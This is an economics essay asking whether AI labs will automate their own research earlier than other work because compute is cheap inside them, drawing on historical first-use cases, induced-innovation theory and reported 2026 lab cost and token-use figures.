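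Neither the aluminium industry nor the carborundum industry began at Niagara. The Pittsburgh Reduction Company started making aluminium in Pittsburgh in 1888 with steam-powered dynamos. Aluminium sold for several dollars a pound in the late 1880s, and its price had fallen to 78 cents by 1893, before Niagara supplied any power. Carborundum's first customers were gem cutters, who bought the abrasive by the carat as a substitute for diamond dust. Both companies could start with expensive electricity because their products were valuable. Cheap electricity later influenced where they expanded, and by 1900 the Pittsburgh company was making five million pounds of aluminium a year.

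### Missiles, satellites and hot castings

An integrated circuit puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow and, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. But they were smaller and lighter and used less power, which mattered a great deal in a rocket. Each Apollo guidance computer contained about 4,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $80,000 to $120,000 for the circuits alone. The other large customer was the Air Force, for its Minuteman II missile. The historian Leslie Berlin, quoted in FedTech (2018), says the Defense Department was "willing to pay almost anything" for a light, reliable circuit.

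Like the Cornish mines, these buyers paid a high price because the alternative cost even more. Every pound of electronics needed extra rocket to lift it, so an expensive circuit could reduce the cost of the whole system. Other customers followed quickly. History of Computer Communications gives the federal government's share of American sales:

| Year | Total sales | Government share |
|---|---|---|
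| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% |

Government purchases rose almost thirtyfold over these years, so its share fell only because other buyers' purchases grew even faster.

Fairchild and Texas Instruments manufactured integrated circuits and could get them at cost, more cheaply than anyone else. Yet neither was an important early user, because neither had much need for a very light computer. Texas Instruments did build a small computer in 1961, with 587 circuits in place of 8,500 components, but the purpose was to impress the Air Force.

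Solar cells followed a similar course, and their developer's own early attempt to use them failed. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, introduced the first practical silicon cell in 1954. The next year Bell tried the cells on a rural telephone line in Georgia. They worked, but they cost hundreds of dollars per watt, and ordinary power was far cheaper. In 1958 the US Navy put six small cells on the satellite Vanguard 1, where their price hardly mattered because no one could change the battery. The satellite's battery-powered transmitter stopped within months, while the solar-powered one lasted until 1964.

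Sunlight is free both on a roof in Georgia and in orbit, and the expensive part of solar power was the cell. But the alternatives to solar power were more expensive in orbit. The first large market on Earth, in the 1970s, was also at sites where other power was expensive, such as offshore oil platforms, which used solar cells to power navigation lights. By then manufacturers had cut the price to roughly $20 a watt. Large-scale generation for the grid took about another thirty years.

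Industrial robots also went first to an employer with an unpleasant job to fill. In 1961 General Motors installed a robot called Unimate at a factory in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. The work was dangerous for people and repetitive enough for a machine that could only repeat a stored sequence of movements. The maker, Unimation, reportedly sold it for much less than it had cost to build. The low price gave General Motors another reason to buy, but Unimation chose that price, and it had nothing to do with where the robot was used.

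### Makers that use their own machines

Some technologies help to produce more of themselves, and their makers are well placed to use them first. AI labs that use their own models in research resemble these makers more than they resemble coal mines, which had cheap coal but bought their steam engines from others. A maker gets its product at cost, understands it better than customers do, and quickly finds out what needs fixing. These advantages usually come together, so telling which one mattered requires details of the particular case.

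Machine tools are the clearest example of this feedback. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws. A long screw in the lathe guides the cutting tool, so errors in that screw reappear in every screw the lathe cuts. Maudslay could correct a guide screw, use it to cut better ones and fit those to his next lathes. Outside customers would have reported faults more slowly, if they noticed them at all. Getting the lathe at cost can't have mattered much to Maudslay, because without it a skilled worker had to spend a long time making each screw by hand. Former employees, including Joseph Whitworth, made precise machine tools a standard commercial product from about the 1830s.

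Chip-design software is the closest parallel to AI research, but its early adoption is harder to explain by a single cause. In the 1960s, circuits became too complicated to draw and check by hand, so companies such as IBM and Texas Instruments wrote design programs for their own engineers. Specialist suppliers became important only around 1981, when Daisy Systems, Mentor Graphics and Valid Logic were starting up. IBM made computers and so had computing time at cost, which fits the idea that cheap inputs lead to early adoption. But the University of California, Berkeley, which did not manufacture computers, produced one of the most influential programs, the circuit simulator SPICE, in the early 1970s. Berkeley and the companies all had expertise in circuits. Chipmakers also knew the limits of their own production processes, which outside programmers could not easily learn.

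Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and controls for machine tools, is the best-known example of robots building robots. In the early 1980s it opened a factory near Mount Fuji where robots loaded computer-controlled machine tools, which made parts for more robots. The machines ran overnight with almost no staff, although people assembled the robots during the day. Fanuc got its equipment at cost, had the expertise to run it and could show the factory to customers. But the factory opened about twenty years after General Motors bought its Unimate, so robots became important in making robots well after they had proved useful elsewhere.

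Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains more generally why users are so often ahead of the market. He defines *lead users* as those who have a need now that many others will have later, and who stand to gain a lot from meeting it. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), he traced 111 innovations in scientific instruments and found that users, mostly researchers who needed a better measurement, had developed 77% of them and manufacturers the rest. His book *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) cites a survey of 136 firms that used software to lay out printed circuit boards. About a quarter of the firms had built their own software.

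Von Hippel's main explanation is the size of the expected benefit. He adds that some information is "sticky", meaning hard to transfer. A researcher who knows exactly how an instrument fails may find it easier to build a new one than to explain the problem to a manufacturer. When both the need and the know-how are inside one organisation, as at Maudslay's workshop, nobody has to transfer the information. In this account, a low input price helps by making experiments cheaper, but it isn't necessary. However, his instrument studies are about who invented something, and inventors who build for themselves are bound to be the first users, so the studies show less about who would first buy a finished product from someone else.

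### Counting the cases

| Technology | First users | Input price there | Value of the output | Time until wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam locomotive | Northern collieries, from 1812 | Coal on site, very cheap | Replaced horses when feed was expensive | 18 years, to the first intercity railway |
| Electrochemical plant | Pittsburgh, 1888; Niagara from 1895 | Costly steam power, then cheap hydropower | Aluminium at several dollars a pound | About 7 years, to expansion at Niagara |
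| Oil-fired boiler | Caspian steamers, 1870 | At most 2s 6d a ton | Replaced coal at up to £5 a ton | About 15 years in Russia, over 40 in navies |
| Integrated circuit | Apollo and Minuteman, 1962 | $20–30 each for Apollo | Less weight and power in flight | 5 years, to a non-government majority |
| Solar cell | Satellites, 1958 | Hundreds of dollars a watt | Power where nobody could change a battery | About 15 years, to remote sites on Earth |
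| Screw-cutting lathe | Maudslay's workshop, about 1800 | Lathe at cost, skilled labour expensive | Accurate screws, including for new lathes | About 30 years |
| Chip-design software | Chip and computer makers, 1960s | Computer time expensive, but at cost for IBM | Circuits too complex to draw by hand | 15 to 20 years |
| Industrial robot | General Motors, 1961 | Reportedly sold below cost | Took people away from hot castings | About 10 years, to car-welding lines |

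A cheap input best explains only one of the eight first uses, the oil-fired boiler. A cheap input and expensive horses together explain locomotives. High value or poor alternatives best explain integrated circuits, solar cells, robots and the start of aluminium production in Pittsburgh. Quick feedback seems to be the best explanation for the lathe, and expertise for chip-design software, though either could have contributed to both. If "first" means the place where an industry first grew large, cheap inputs also best explain aluminium, which raises their total to two cases and part of a third.

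Eight cases are too few to estimate precisely how common each pattern is. If they were a random sample, one success in eight would give an exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of under 1% to about 53%. Counting locomotives and aluminium as successes too would make it three in eight, with an interval of roughly 9% to 76%.

They are not a random sample either. Locomotives, Niagara and Baku are well-known comparisons because they resemble the Newcomen engine, while integrated circuits and solar cells are on the list because they don't. Changing the mixture would change the count. Memory creates a similar bias in anyone who looks for precedents. Suppose cheap inputs really decided the first use of 20% of technologies, and people were three times as likely to remember those cases when they thought about steam engines. The remembered share would then be

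(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%,

more than twice the true one.

The list also leaves out technologies that never spread. After the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, inventors promoted steam carriages for ordinary roads, canal barges pulled by locomotives on the towpath, and "atmospheric" railways that moved carriages with a vacuum. These had the same British coal as the railways, but most of them failed. Histories of technology cover successes more than failures, so there may be many other machines that were adopted only where an input was cheap, or that failed even there.

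Hindsight makes all of these explanations look better than they are. First users must gain something from adopting early, so a historian can nearly always find either a low price or a pressing need. A fairer test is to apply the rule before the outcome is known. Someone who expected new technologies to catch on where they cost least would have wrongly picked Fairchild and Texas Instruments in 1961 as the main users of integrated circuits, and Bell's telephone network in 1954 as the main user of solar cells.

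## What induced-innovation theory predicts

Induced innovation is the economic theory that the relative prices of inputs steer which technologies people adopt and invent. Its predictions are fixed in advance, so it is harder to fit to a conclusion with hindsight than a list of cases is. John Hicks set out the theory in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He wrote that when one input becomes cheaper relative to another, people can make more of the goods that use a lot of it, adopt known methods that were not profitable before, or search for new methods that use more of the cheap input and less of the expensive one.

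The forecast about AI labs involves both adopting known methods and inventing new ones. A lab can use the agents it already sells for its own research, much as a colliery might buy a Newcomen engine because it had coal on site. The lab's low price for compute is a direct advantage here. The lab can also develop new agents designed for research, as Watt searched for a new method, and then it has to consider who else might buy them.

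Hicks called inventions that result from a change in prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He expected nearly all induced inventions to save labour, because in Europe capital had been growing faster than the workforce for centuries. He also noted that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, had anyone known about them. An AI agent that could do a researcher's job might well be the second kind. Cheap compute might be the reason a lab developed it, but outside firms would want it as soon as they could buy it, even at list price.

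### Does a firm care which cost it cuts?

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that a business wants to reduce its total costs and has no reason to favour one kind of saving over another. Even if wages rise, a firm will welcome an invention that saves a dollar of materials as much as one that saves a dollar of labour. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) quotes Salter and adds that competitive firms hire each input until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, so no input is really "cheap" or "dear" to them. Salter's objection applies only to invention, and he did not deny that firms choose among known techniques according to price.

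Charles Kennedy replied in 1964 by asking what inventors could achieve with a fixed effort. He supposed that they face a frontier of possible innovations, on which a larger saving of one input means a smaller saving of another. Let *a* be the percentage by which an innovation cuts the labour needed per unit of output and *b* the percentage by which it cuts some other input, such as compute. If labour makes up a share *s* of total cost, then

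fall in unit cost ≈ *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

The firm picks the point on the frontier where this sum is largest. Suppose the frontier is *a*² + *b*² = 100, so that inventors could cut either input by 10% if they ignored the other. The sum is then largest when *a*/*b* = *s*/(1 − *s*). When labour is 80% of cost, the firm aims to cut labour by 9.7% and compute by 2.4%, and its unit cost falls by about 8.2%. When compute is 80% of cost, the firm aims to cut compute by 9.7% and labour by 2.4%.

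A firm that only wants to cut total cost still has a reason to focus on saving one input because of that input's share of its budget, which depends on quantity as well as price. This is a problem for the forecast because a lab uses an enormous amount of compute, even if each unit is cheap. If the lab spends more on research compute than on researchers, Kennedy's model implies that it should put more effort into saving compute than into replacing staff.

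William Nordhaus criticized Kennedy's frontier in 1973 because its shape stays the same whatever inventors have worked on before. In reality, one discovery makes others easier. Economists largely dropped the theory until Daron Acemoglu revived it around 2000 with a model in which inventors earn profits from selling what they invent.

### High wages, cheap coal and spinning machines

Economic historians have also long used the idea, and its best-known modern defender is Robert Allen. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, he argues that eighteenth-century Britain had remarkably high wages and cheap energy, so the steam engine, the spinning jenny, the water frame and the coke-fired blast furnace were profitable there but not elsewhere. He thinks the same prices explain why people invented these machines in Britain, since inventing is expensive and nobody would pay to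 develop a machine with no buyers. His article for VoxEU gives the example of kilns. English kilns wasted heat because fuel was cheap, while builders in China, where fuel was expensive, led the hot air through a series of chambers to use most of its heat.

The jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, illustrates the argument. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2013) estimates the annual return a woman would have earned by buying one at various dates. The return would have been below 3% before 1700, 20% in 1700 and about 33% by the middle of the century. He puts the minimum needed to attract investment at 15%. The return rose because labour became more expensive, as the growing wool industry needed so many spinners that their earnings went from a third of a northern building labourer's wage to two-thirds. The estimated return on Arkwright's water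 frame, which spun cotton with rollers in a mill, rose similarly, from under 3% to 20%.

These figures explain well why nobody mechanised spinning in the seventeenth century, but they explain the timing of the jenny less well. By Allen's estimate, a jenny would have been worth buying from about 1700. James Hargreaves did not build one until the 1760s, so an invention can apparently come two generations after prices make it worthwhile.

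Critics have attacked the wage figures. Jane Humphries argues that manufacturers built factories to exploit a plentiful supply of badly paid women and children, which would make the industrial revolution a response to low wages. Allen answers that the spinning jenny and the water frame replaced women and children working by hand with women and children working at machines, so they did not bring in cheaper workers. He also finds that British women and children earned more than French ones. And if a machine let an employer replace men with cheaper workers, it would save the most where men's wages were high. A commentator published by Equitable Growth also sees Humphries' critique as support for Allen's theory.

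The dispute then moved to the spinners' earnings. Humphries and Benjamin Schneider built the first long-run series of wages for hand spinning in Britain and concluded that spinners were not part of a high-wage economy. They defend that series against Allen in *Losing the thread* (2020), objecting that nobody knows how many spinners were as sturdy and hard-working as the one he treats as typical, and that he changed the trend by dropping an earlier high point of 12 pence a day. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replies that their data are of little use for judging the incentive to mechanise and offers new evidence for his earlier estimates. Stephenson (2018), in *Mistaken wages*, argues separately that the London day rates Allen uses were well above what workers actually took home. Historians disagree about the pay for one of the most common jobs in eighteenth-century England, so any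 account that rests on a precise ratio of wages to machine prices deserves some caution.

Another group of critics, Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, argues that skill mattered more than prices. Their study *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020) compares the growth of textiles in 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. The industry grew most in counties that began with low wages and strong mechanical skills. Literacy, access to capital and closeness to coal did not help to predict growth. They argue that coal mattered indirectly, because it provided cheap heat for metalworking over several centuries, and metalworking trained the artisans who could later build textile machines.

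Allen (2010) answers arguments of this kind by attributing Britain's human capital and engineering ability to its success in trade, which he also credits for its high wages. His wage data are also compatible with the county result. Between 1700 and 1760, labourers in the north of England earned about half as much as those in London, but still about 50% more than those in northern Italy. Textile manufacturers could therefore have chosen a lower-wage part of a high-wage country. Other cases are harder for his theory to explain. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Italians were throwing silk (twisting it into yarn) by machine before 1700, and that Scotland industrialised almost as early as England despite lower wages.

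Cheap compute, like cheap heat, may help AI labs mainly by letting their staff run more experiments and become more skilled. High pay also does not always make labour expensive relative to what it produces. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argued in *Precocious Albion* (2014) that British workers earned more partly because they were better fed and more productive. If an AI researcher earns ten times as much as another programmer because of judgement that no agent has, the salary is a poor guide to what a lab would save by using agents.

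### The price of a good and the size of its market

Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gives inventors two things to consider. Suppose one set of tools works with labour, *L*, and another with a different input, *Z*. Tools that help to make an expensive good are worth more to their users, which is the price effect. Tools that work with a plentiful input have more users, which is the market-size effect. The profit from inventing for *Z*, relative to the profit from inventing for *L*, is

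relative profit = (*p*<sub>Z</sub> / *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/β</sup> × (*Z* / *L*).

Here *p*<sub>Z</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are the prices of the goods made with each input, and β is the share of a good's cost that goes to the input, with the rest going to its tools. The first part of the formula is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. A larger supply of *Z* increases the market-size effect but reduces the price effect, because producing more of the good made with *Z* lowers its price.

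The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides which effect wins. It measures how readily users switch between inputs: if *Z* becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, they use about σ% more *Z* relative to labour. Once the model works out the prices, relative profit is proportional to

(*N*<sub>Z</sub> / *N*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>−1/σ</sup> × (*Z* / *L*)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>,

where *N*<sub>Z</sub> and *N*<sub>L</sub> are the stocks of tools that already exist for each input. If σ is above 1, a larger supply of *Z* makes it more profitable to invent for *Z*. If σ is below 1, it makes it more profitable to invent for labour. Over time, inventors respond until *N*<sub>Z</sub>/*N*<sub>L</sub> has changed in proportion to (*Z*/*L*)<sup>σ−1</sup>, and the price of *Z* relative to the wage has changed in proportion to (*Z*/*L*)<sup>σ−2</sup>.

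Suppose the supply of compute grows fourfold relative to the supply of researchers. Each figure below is a multiple of its starting value.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit at first | Relative stock of tools later | Relative price of compute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4 | 2.5 | 16 | 4 |

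When σ is 3, inventors produce so many tools for using compute that its price relative to researchers' wages rises to four times its starting level, even though compute is more plentiful. Acemoglu calls this strong bias, and in this version of the model it happens whenever σ is above 2. When σ is 0.5, compute and researchers are poor substitutes, so extra compute makes researchers the bottleneck and inventors concentrate on making them more productive.

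How easily compute can substitute for researchers in AI research is uncertain. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute and researchers were good substitutes in the simpler version of their model, but hardly substitutes at all in a version that accounted for the need to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest systems. Acemoglu's model therefore gives opposite predictions depending on which estimate is used.

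### How strongly invention responds to prices

Most of the evidence comes from energy, because its price has moved sharply for reasons that have little to do with any one manufacturer. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1998), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied room air conditioners, central air conditioners and gas water heaters sold in the United States. They used Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993 to work out which combinations of price, energy use and other features manufacturers could offer each year. They treated an outward shift in the whole set as a faster rate of innovation and a tilt towards low energy use as a change in its direction.

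Newell and colleagues found that energy prices did not affect the overall rate of innovation. Prices did affect the direction of innovation for some products, and they influenced which of the feasible models manufacturers chose to sell. Manufacturers responded considerably more strongly to prices after the government required energy labels, so buyers apparently had to notice the savings before manufacturers would pursue them. Much of the improvement in efficiency was unrelated to prices or regulation.

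*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) related American patents for energy technologies between 1970 and 1994 to energy prices and to the quality of earlier knowledge, measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones. Both had strong positive effects on patenting. The long-run price elasticity was about 0.35, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patents' share of all patents by about 3.5%. If compute-saving inventions responded in the same way, a fourfold difference in the price of compute would change their share by a factor of about 1.6 (4<sup>0.35</sup>), which is noticeable but modest for such a large difference in price.

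The best natural experiment is the British cotton industry during the American Civil War, when mills lost much of their supply from the Southern states and had to switch to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used the switch to test Acemoglu's model. Inventors developed machinery suited to Indian cotton, and as mills adopted it, the price of Indian cotton recovered relative to other kinds, even though Indian cotton was still relatively abundant. Hanlon regards this as the first empirical test of the model's two main predictions, and the results support both. Cotton machinery could not have caused the war, so the direction of cause and effect is unusually clear. But this is one episode, in an industry whose inputs were close substitutes.

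The largest sample comes from cars. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracked individual firms' patents across 80 countries, separating "clean" patents, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, from "dirty" ones for combustion engines. Firms exposed to higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. A 10% higher price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents, a much stronger response than Popp found. Firms also tended to keep working on whatever they had patented before. The paper used this tendency to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise before clean technology overtook dirty.

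Induced innovation is therefore real, but its strength varies. However, all four studies looked at prices that many buyers faced. None covered a company that, like an AI lab, makes an input, sells it at a markup and invents things that use it. When such a company invents for its own use, only its internal cost for the input matters, but when it invents for sale, the price its customers pay for the input matters too.

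### Pay against payroll

Pay per worker and total payroll lead to different predictions about how early AI research will be automated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* gives employment and median pay for American occupations in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in stock-based pay, on top of salary.

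The last two columns of the table compare an hour's pay with the cost of an AI agent that can do an hour of the work. The comparison uses a 2,000-hour year and invented agent costs of $30 at list price and $7.50 at a lab's own cost.

| Group | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Agent at list price, share of pay | Agent at lab's cost, share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff (stock only) | 4,000 | $1,500,000 | $6 billion | 4% | 1% |
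| Computer and information research scientists | 40,000 | $141,000 | $5.6 billion | 43% | 11% |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $133,000 | $226 billion | 45% | 11% |
| Lawyers | 860,000 | $151,000 | $130 billion | 40% | 10% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | $43,000 | $120 billion | 140% | 35% |

Judged by pay, the incentive to automate is far stronger for lab staff than for the other groups in the table, mostly because of their high wages rather than cheap compute. Even at list price, the agent would cost only 4% of a lab employee's stock pay. For every other group, the share is higher even at a lab's internal cost. Cheap compute changes the decision only for the customer service representative, whom the agent could replace profitably inside a lab but not at an outside firm.

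The comparison assumes that an hour of each job takes the same amount of compute to automate. Research probably takes more, since the agent also needs to run experiments. If an hour of research took 35 times as much compute as an hour of customer service, the extra compute would cancel out the difference in pay.

Market size favours automating nearly any other job before AI research. Employers pay software developers about forty times as much in total as they pay research scientists, the closest official category to AI researchers. The match is imperfect, because many research scientists work on other things and labs also hire people as software developers. A tool that saved 10% of developers' pay would be worth about $23 billion a year to American employers, while the same percentage saving on OpenAI's stock pay would be worth $0.6 billion. OpenAI would earn more by selling the tool than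 by using it if it could charge American customers 3% of what they saved, even without counting customers elsewhere.

But the two markets overlap. Much AI research is programming, so a lab that develops a coding agent for the large market gets a research tool at little extra cost. If market size drives automation, coding inside labs should be automated at about the same time as coding elsewhere. Tasks specific to research, such as deciding which experiment should get a large share of the chips, should come later because few outsiders would pay for a tool that does them. If cheap compute were the main driver, labs would be clearly ahead in both coding and research-specific tasks.

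### What the theory leaves out

Payrolls don't show whether anyone can build the tool. Acemoglu's model has a term for how easily research on each kind of tool produces results, but it takes the value as given. If tools for *Z* become twice as easy to invent and σ is 2, the relative stock of those tools ends up four times as large. Programming may have this kind of advantage, because a computer can often check the result, and a developer can train a model on millions of such checks. This advantage doesn't come from prices, and it could easily outweigh a difference in pay or market size.

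Rosenberg, by contrast, thought that the wish to save money is always present and so explains little about timing, while a bottleneck in production gives engineers a specific problem to solve. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited a steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, instead of 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could not stand the strain, so manufacturers had to redesign almost every part of them. Similarly, when agents write code quickly, researchers are left waiting for experiments to run or for someone to check the results, and those steps become the obvious ones to improve. A lab would notice such a bottleneck sooner than an outside supplier. It might then automate tasks in the order they become bottlenecks, with relative prices playing only a minor role.

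The model also assumes that inventors sell to whoever will pay. But AI labs compete with one another, and a lab that develops an excellent research agent may refuse to sell it because the keenest buyers would be its rivals. If the lab keeps the agent to itself, the size of the outside market doesn't affect how much the lab gains from building it. Competition also makes speed more valuable. Suppose a research agent saves a lab $0.6 billion in pay and brings its next model forward by two months, and the model will earn $1 billion a month. The earlier launch is worth $2 billion, more than three times the saving in pay, but a comparison of payrolls would leave it out.

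The largest omission is that research can speed up later research. Aghion and colleagues found a mild version of this in cars, where work on electric cars makes further work on electric cars easier. A research agent could help build its own successor, whereas a customer service agent does little to improve the next one. If a first improvement makes research 10% faster, and each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to 20% (10% ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If each gain led to another just as large, the gains would continue until something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, became the limit. A lab that expected even the smaller of these effects would have reason to automate research ahead of occupations with much larger payrolls, even if it paid list price for compute.

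## What compute costs an AI lab and what it costs everyone else

AI labs buy compute by the chip-hour and sell much of it as tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A lab's discount is the gap between what those tokens cost to produce and what customers pay for them. Company accounts give a rough idea of its size, but they don't show whether the discount is real, because that depends on what else the lab could have done with the chips.

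### The discount in the accounts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus (an S-1) in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. According to the research firm Sacra, that was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. This spending therefore rose from about 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

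Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after compute spending in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Some of that compute went to research, so the margin after compute on serving customers alone must have been higher.

If *m* is the margin and *P* the list price, tokens cost the lab *P*(1 − *m*), and an outsider pays 1/(1 − *m*) times as much as the lab.

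| Margin after compute | Lab's cost per $1 of tokens | Outsider's price as a multiple of lab's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (minimum, third quarter) | 58 cents | 1.7 |
| 52% (minimum, second quarter) | 48 cents | 2.1 |
| 85% | 15 cents | 6.7 |

The last row uses the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That margin can't account for all of Anthropic's compute, which took about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. If the margin is what remained after the cost of serving customers in the second quarter, serving would have taken 15 of those 48 cents. The other 33 cents, or 69% of compute spending, would have gone to research, training and other internal work. This would be close to the split at OpenAI in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of the company's $7 billion in compute spending went to research and development.

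PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated, before the accounts were public, that the second-quarter gross margin was only about 44%. Gross margins usually also deduct costs such as customer support, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 52% minimum, but it suggests that the 85% figure leaves out some costs. The reasonable range for the discount is therefore wide, and outsiders might pay anywhere from twice to more than six times what the tokens cost Anthropic.

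These are average costs, and Anthropic's newest chips cost more. Sacra reports that the company blamed the drop in its ratio mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by about $5.2 billion and compute spending by about $4.2 billion, or $1.24 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Part of the new compute may have gone to research or been meant for future customers. Still, if a lab has to rent more chips to give its researchers more agents, the relevant cost is the price of those chips, so its discount is smaller than the average suggests.

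### One researcher's tokens for one day

OpenAI values its researchers' use of AI at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a median of $2,400 per researcher per day for October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the mid-August median at just over $600 a day and says the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. A fourfold rise in about two months fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

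Stock pay at OpenAI averages $6,000 a day over 250 working days, and a typical researcher probably costs more once salary is added. The median American software developer earns $532 a day. The table compares both pay figures with the $2,400 of tokens. The two margins are based on Anthropic's accounts and may not match OpenAI's, and the electricity figure is an invented 5% of list price.

| How OpenAI might price the tokens | Cost per day | Share of OpenAI stock pay | Share of a median developer's pay |
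|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, electricity only | $120 | 2% | 23% |
| Average cost at an 85% margin | $360 | 6% | 68% |
| Average cost at a 50% margin | $1,200 | 20% | 226% |
| Chips full, customers waiting at list price | $2,400 | 40% | 451% |

When customers are waiting, the discount vanishes, whatever the chips cost to rent.

Even then the tokens cost less than half of a researcher's pay. Whether they are worth buying depends on how much they add to the researcher's work. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. On a team of ten, four people's stock pay is $24,000 a day, and the other six would use $14,400 of tokens at list price. If the respondents' judgement is right, OpenAI would gain from that trade even without a discount. Respondents didn't actually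 have to give up any colleagues, so the 40% may be too high. But the agents would cost more at list price than the people they replaced only if the true figure were below about 29%.

The discount could determine whether ordinary employers use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. A developer who used as many tokens as OpenAI's median researcher would cost an employer $600,000 a year in tokens, more than four times the median developer's pay. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. OpenAI's researchers have already passed that point at list prices. If the true cost inside the lab were only $360 a day, an employer with the same discount might well use agents as heavily.

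The price an individual researcher faces also matters. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that OpenAI doesn't cap employees' usage. A researcher who pays nothing has little reason to stop before another token is nearly worthless, so some of the $2,400 probably buys very little. That researcher is in the position closest to a colliery burning slack coal, although the company still pays for the tokens.

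According to SmarterX, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI produced 13 times as much with the company's AI tools as in the previous November, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. Tokens are free to both groups, and compute costs OpenAI the same for both. Output is a poor measure of automation, and the two groups may have started from very different levels. But the gap supports the suspicion that cheap compute alone doesn't favor research over other work, and that the work itself or the researchers' familiarity with the tools matters more.

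### Why coal stayed cheap at the mine

The difference between coal and compute is easiest to see in what a producer keeps after paying for delivery:

price the producer keeps = price paid by the customer − cost of delivery.

Around 1800, coal cost 46s 8d a ton in the most expensive county and 6s 4d in the cheapest. If transport accounted for the whole difference of 40s 4d, a mine in the cheapest county kept 6s 4d a ton whether it sold the coal there or in the most expensive county, so it gave up nothing by burning the coal locally. Slack, the small pieces and dust left from mining, was often not worth transporting.

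A million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes, so delivering them costs almost nothing, and the lab keeps nearly the whole list price wherever the customer is. A high price outside the lab therefore makes internal use expensive, because the lab gives up that revenue when it uses the compute itself.

A lab can still have a real discount if it must lower its prices to sell more. Suppose it sells 100 units at $4 each, and could sell 110 only by charging everyone $3.80. Its revenue would rise from $400 to $418, so the ten extra units would bring in just $1.80 each. Using them for research therefore costs the lab $1.80 a unit in lost revenue, less than half of what an outsider pays. In general, the revenue from one more unit is

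*P* × (1 − 1/*e*),

where *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With *e* at 2, the discount is 50%. If rivals sell close substitutes, customers move more readily in response to price, and with *e* at 10 the discount is only 10%.

Premise 2, that compute is cheapest inside labs, depends on the lab's costs and also on the lab having no close competitors and no queue of customers. A lab that is turning customers away at $4 can sell another unit at $4 without cutting the price for anyone, so keeping that unit for its own research costs it the full $4.

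### Idle chips and quiet hours

Slack coal does have a possible equivalent in chips that would otherwise stand idle. Labs need enough chips to serve customers at the busiest time of day, and some have nothing to do at night. If *c* is the cost of electricity and *f* is the chance that a paying customer would have taken the chip time, the expected cost of using it internally is

*c* + *f* × (*P* − *c*).

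The researcher's $2,400 of tokens, which take $120 of electricity, cost the lab $120 if no customer wants the chips, $1,260 if there is a 50% chance that a customer would have taken them, and $2,400 if a customer certainly would have.

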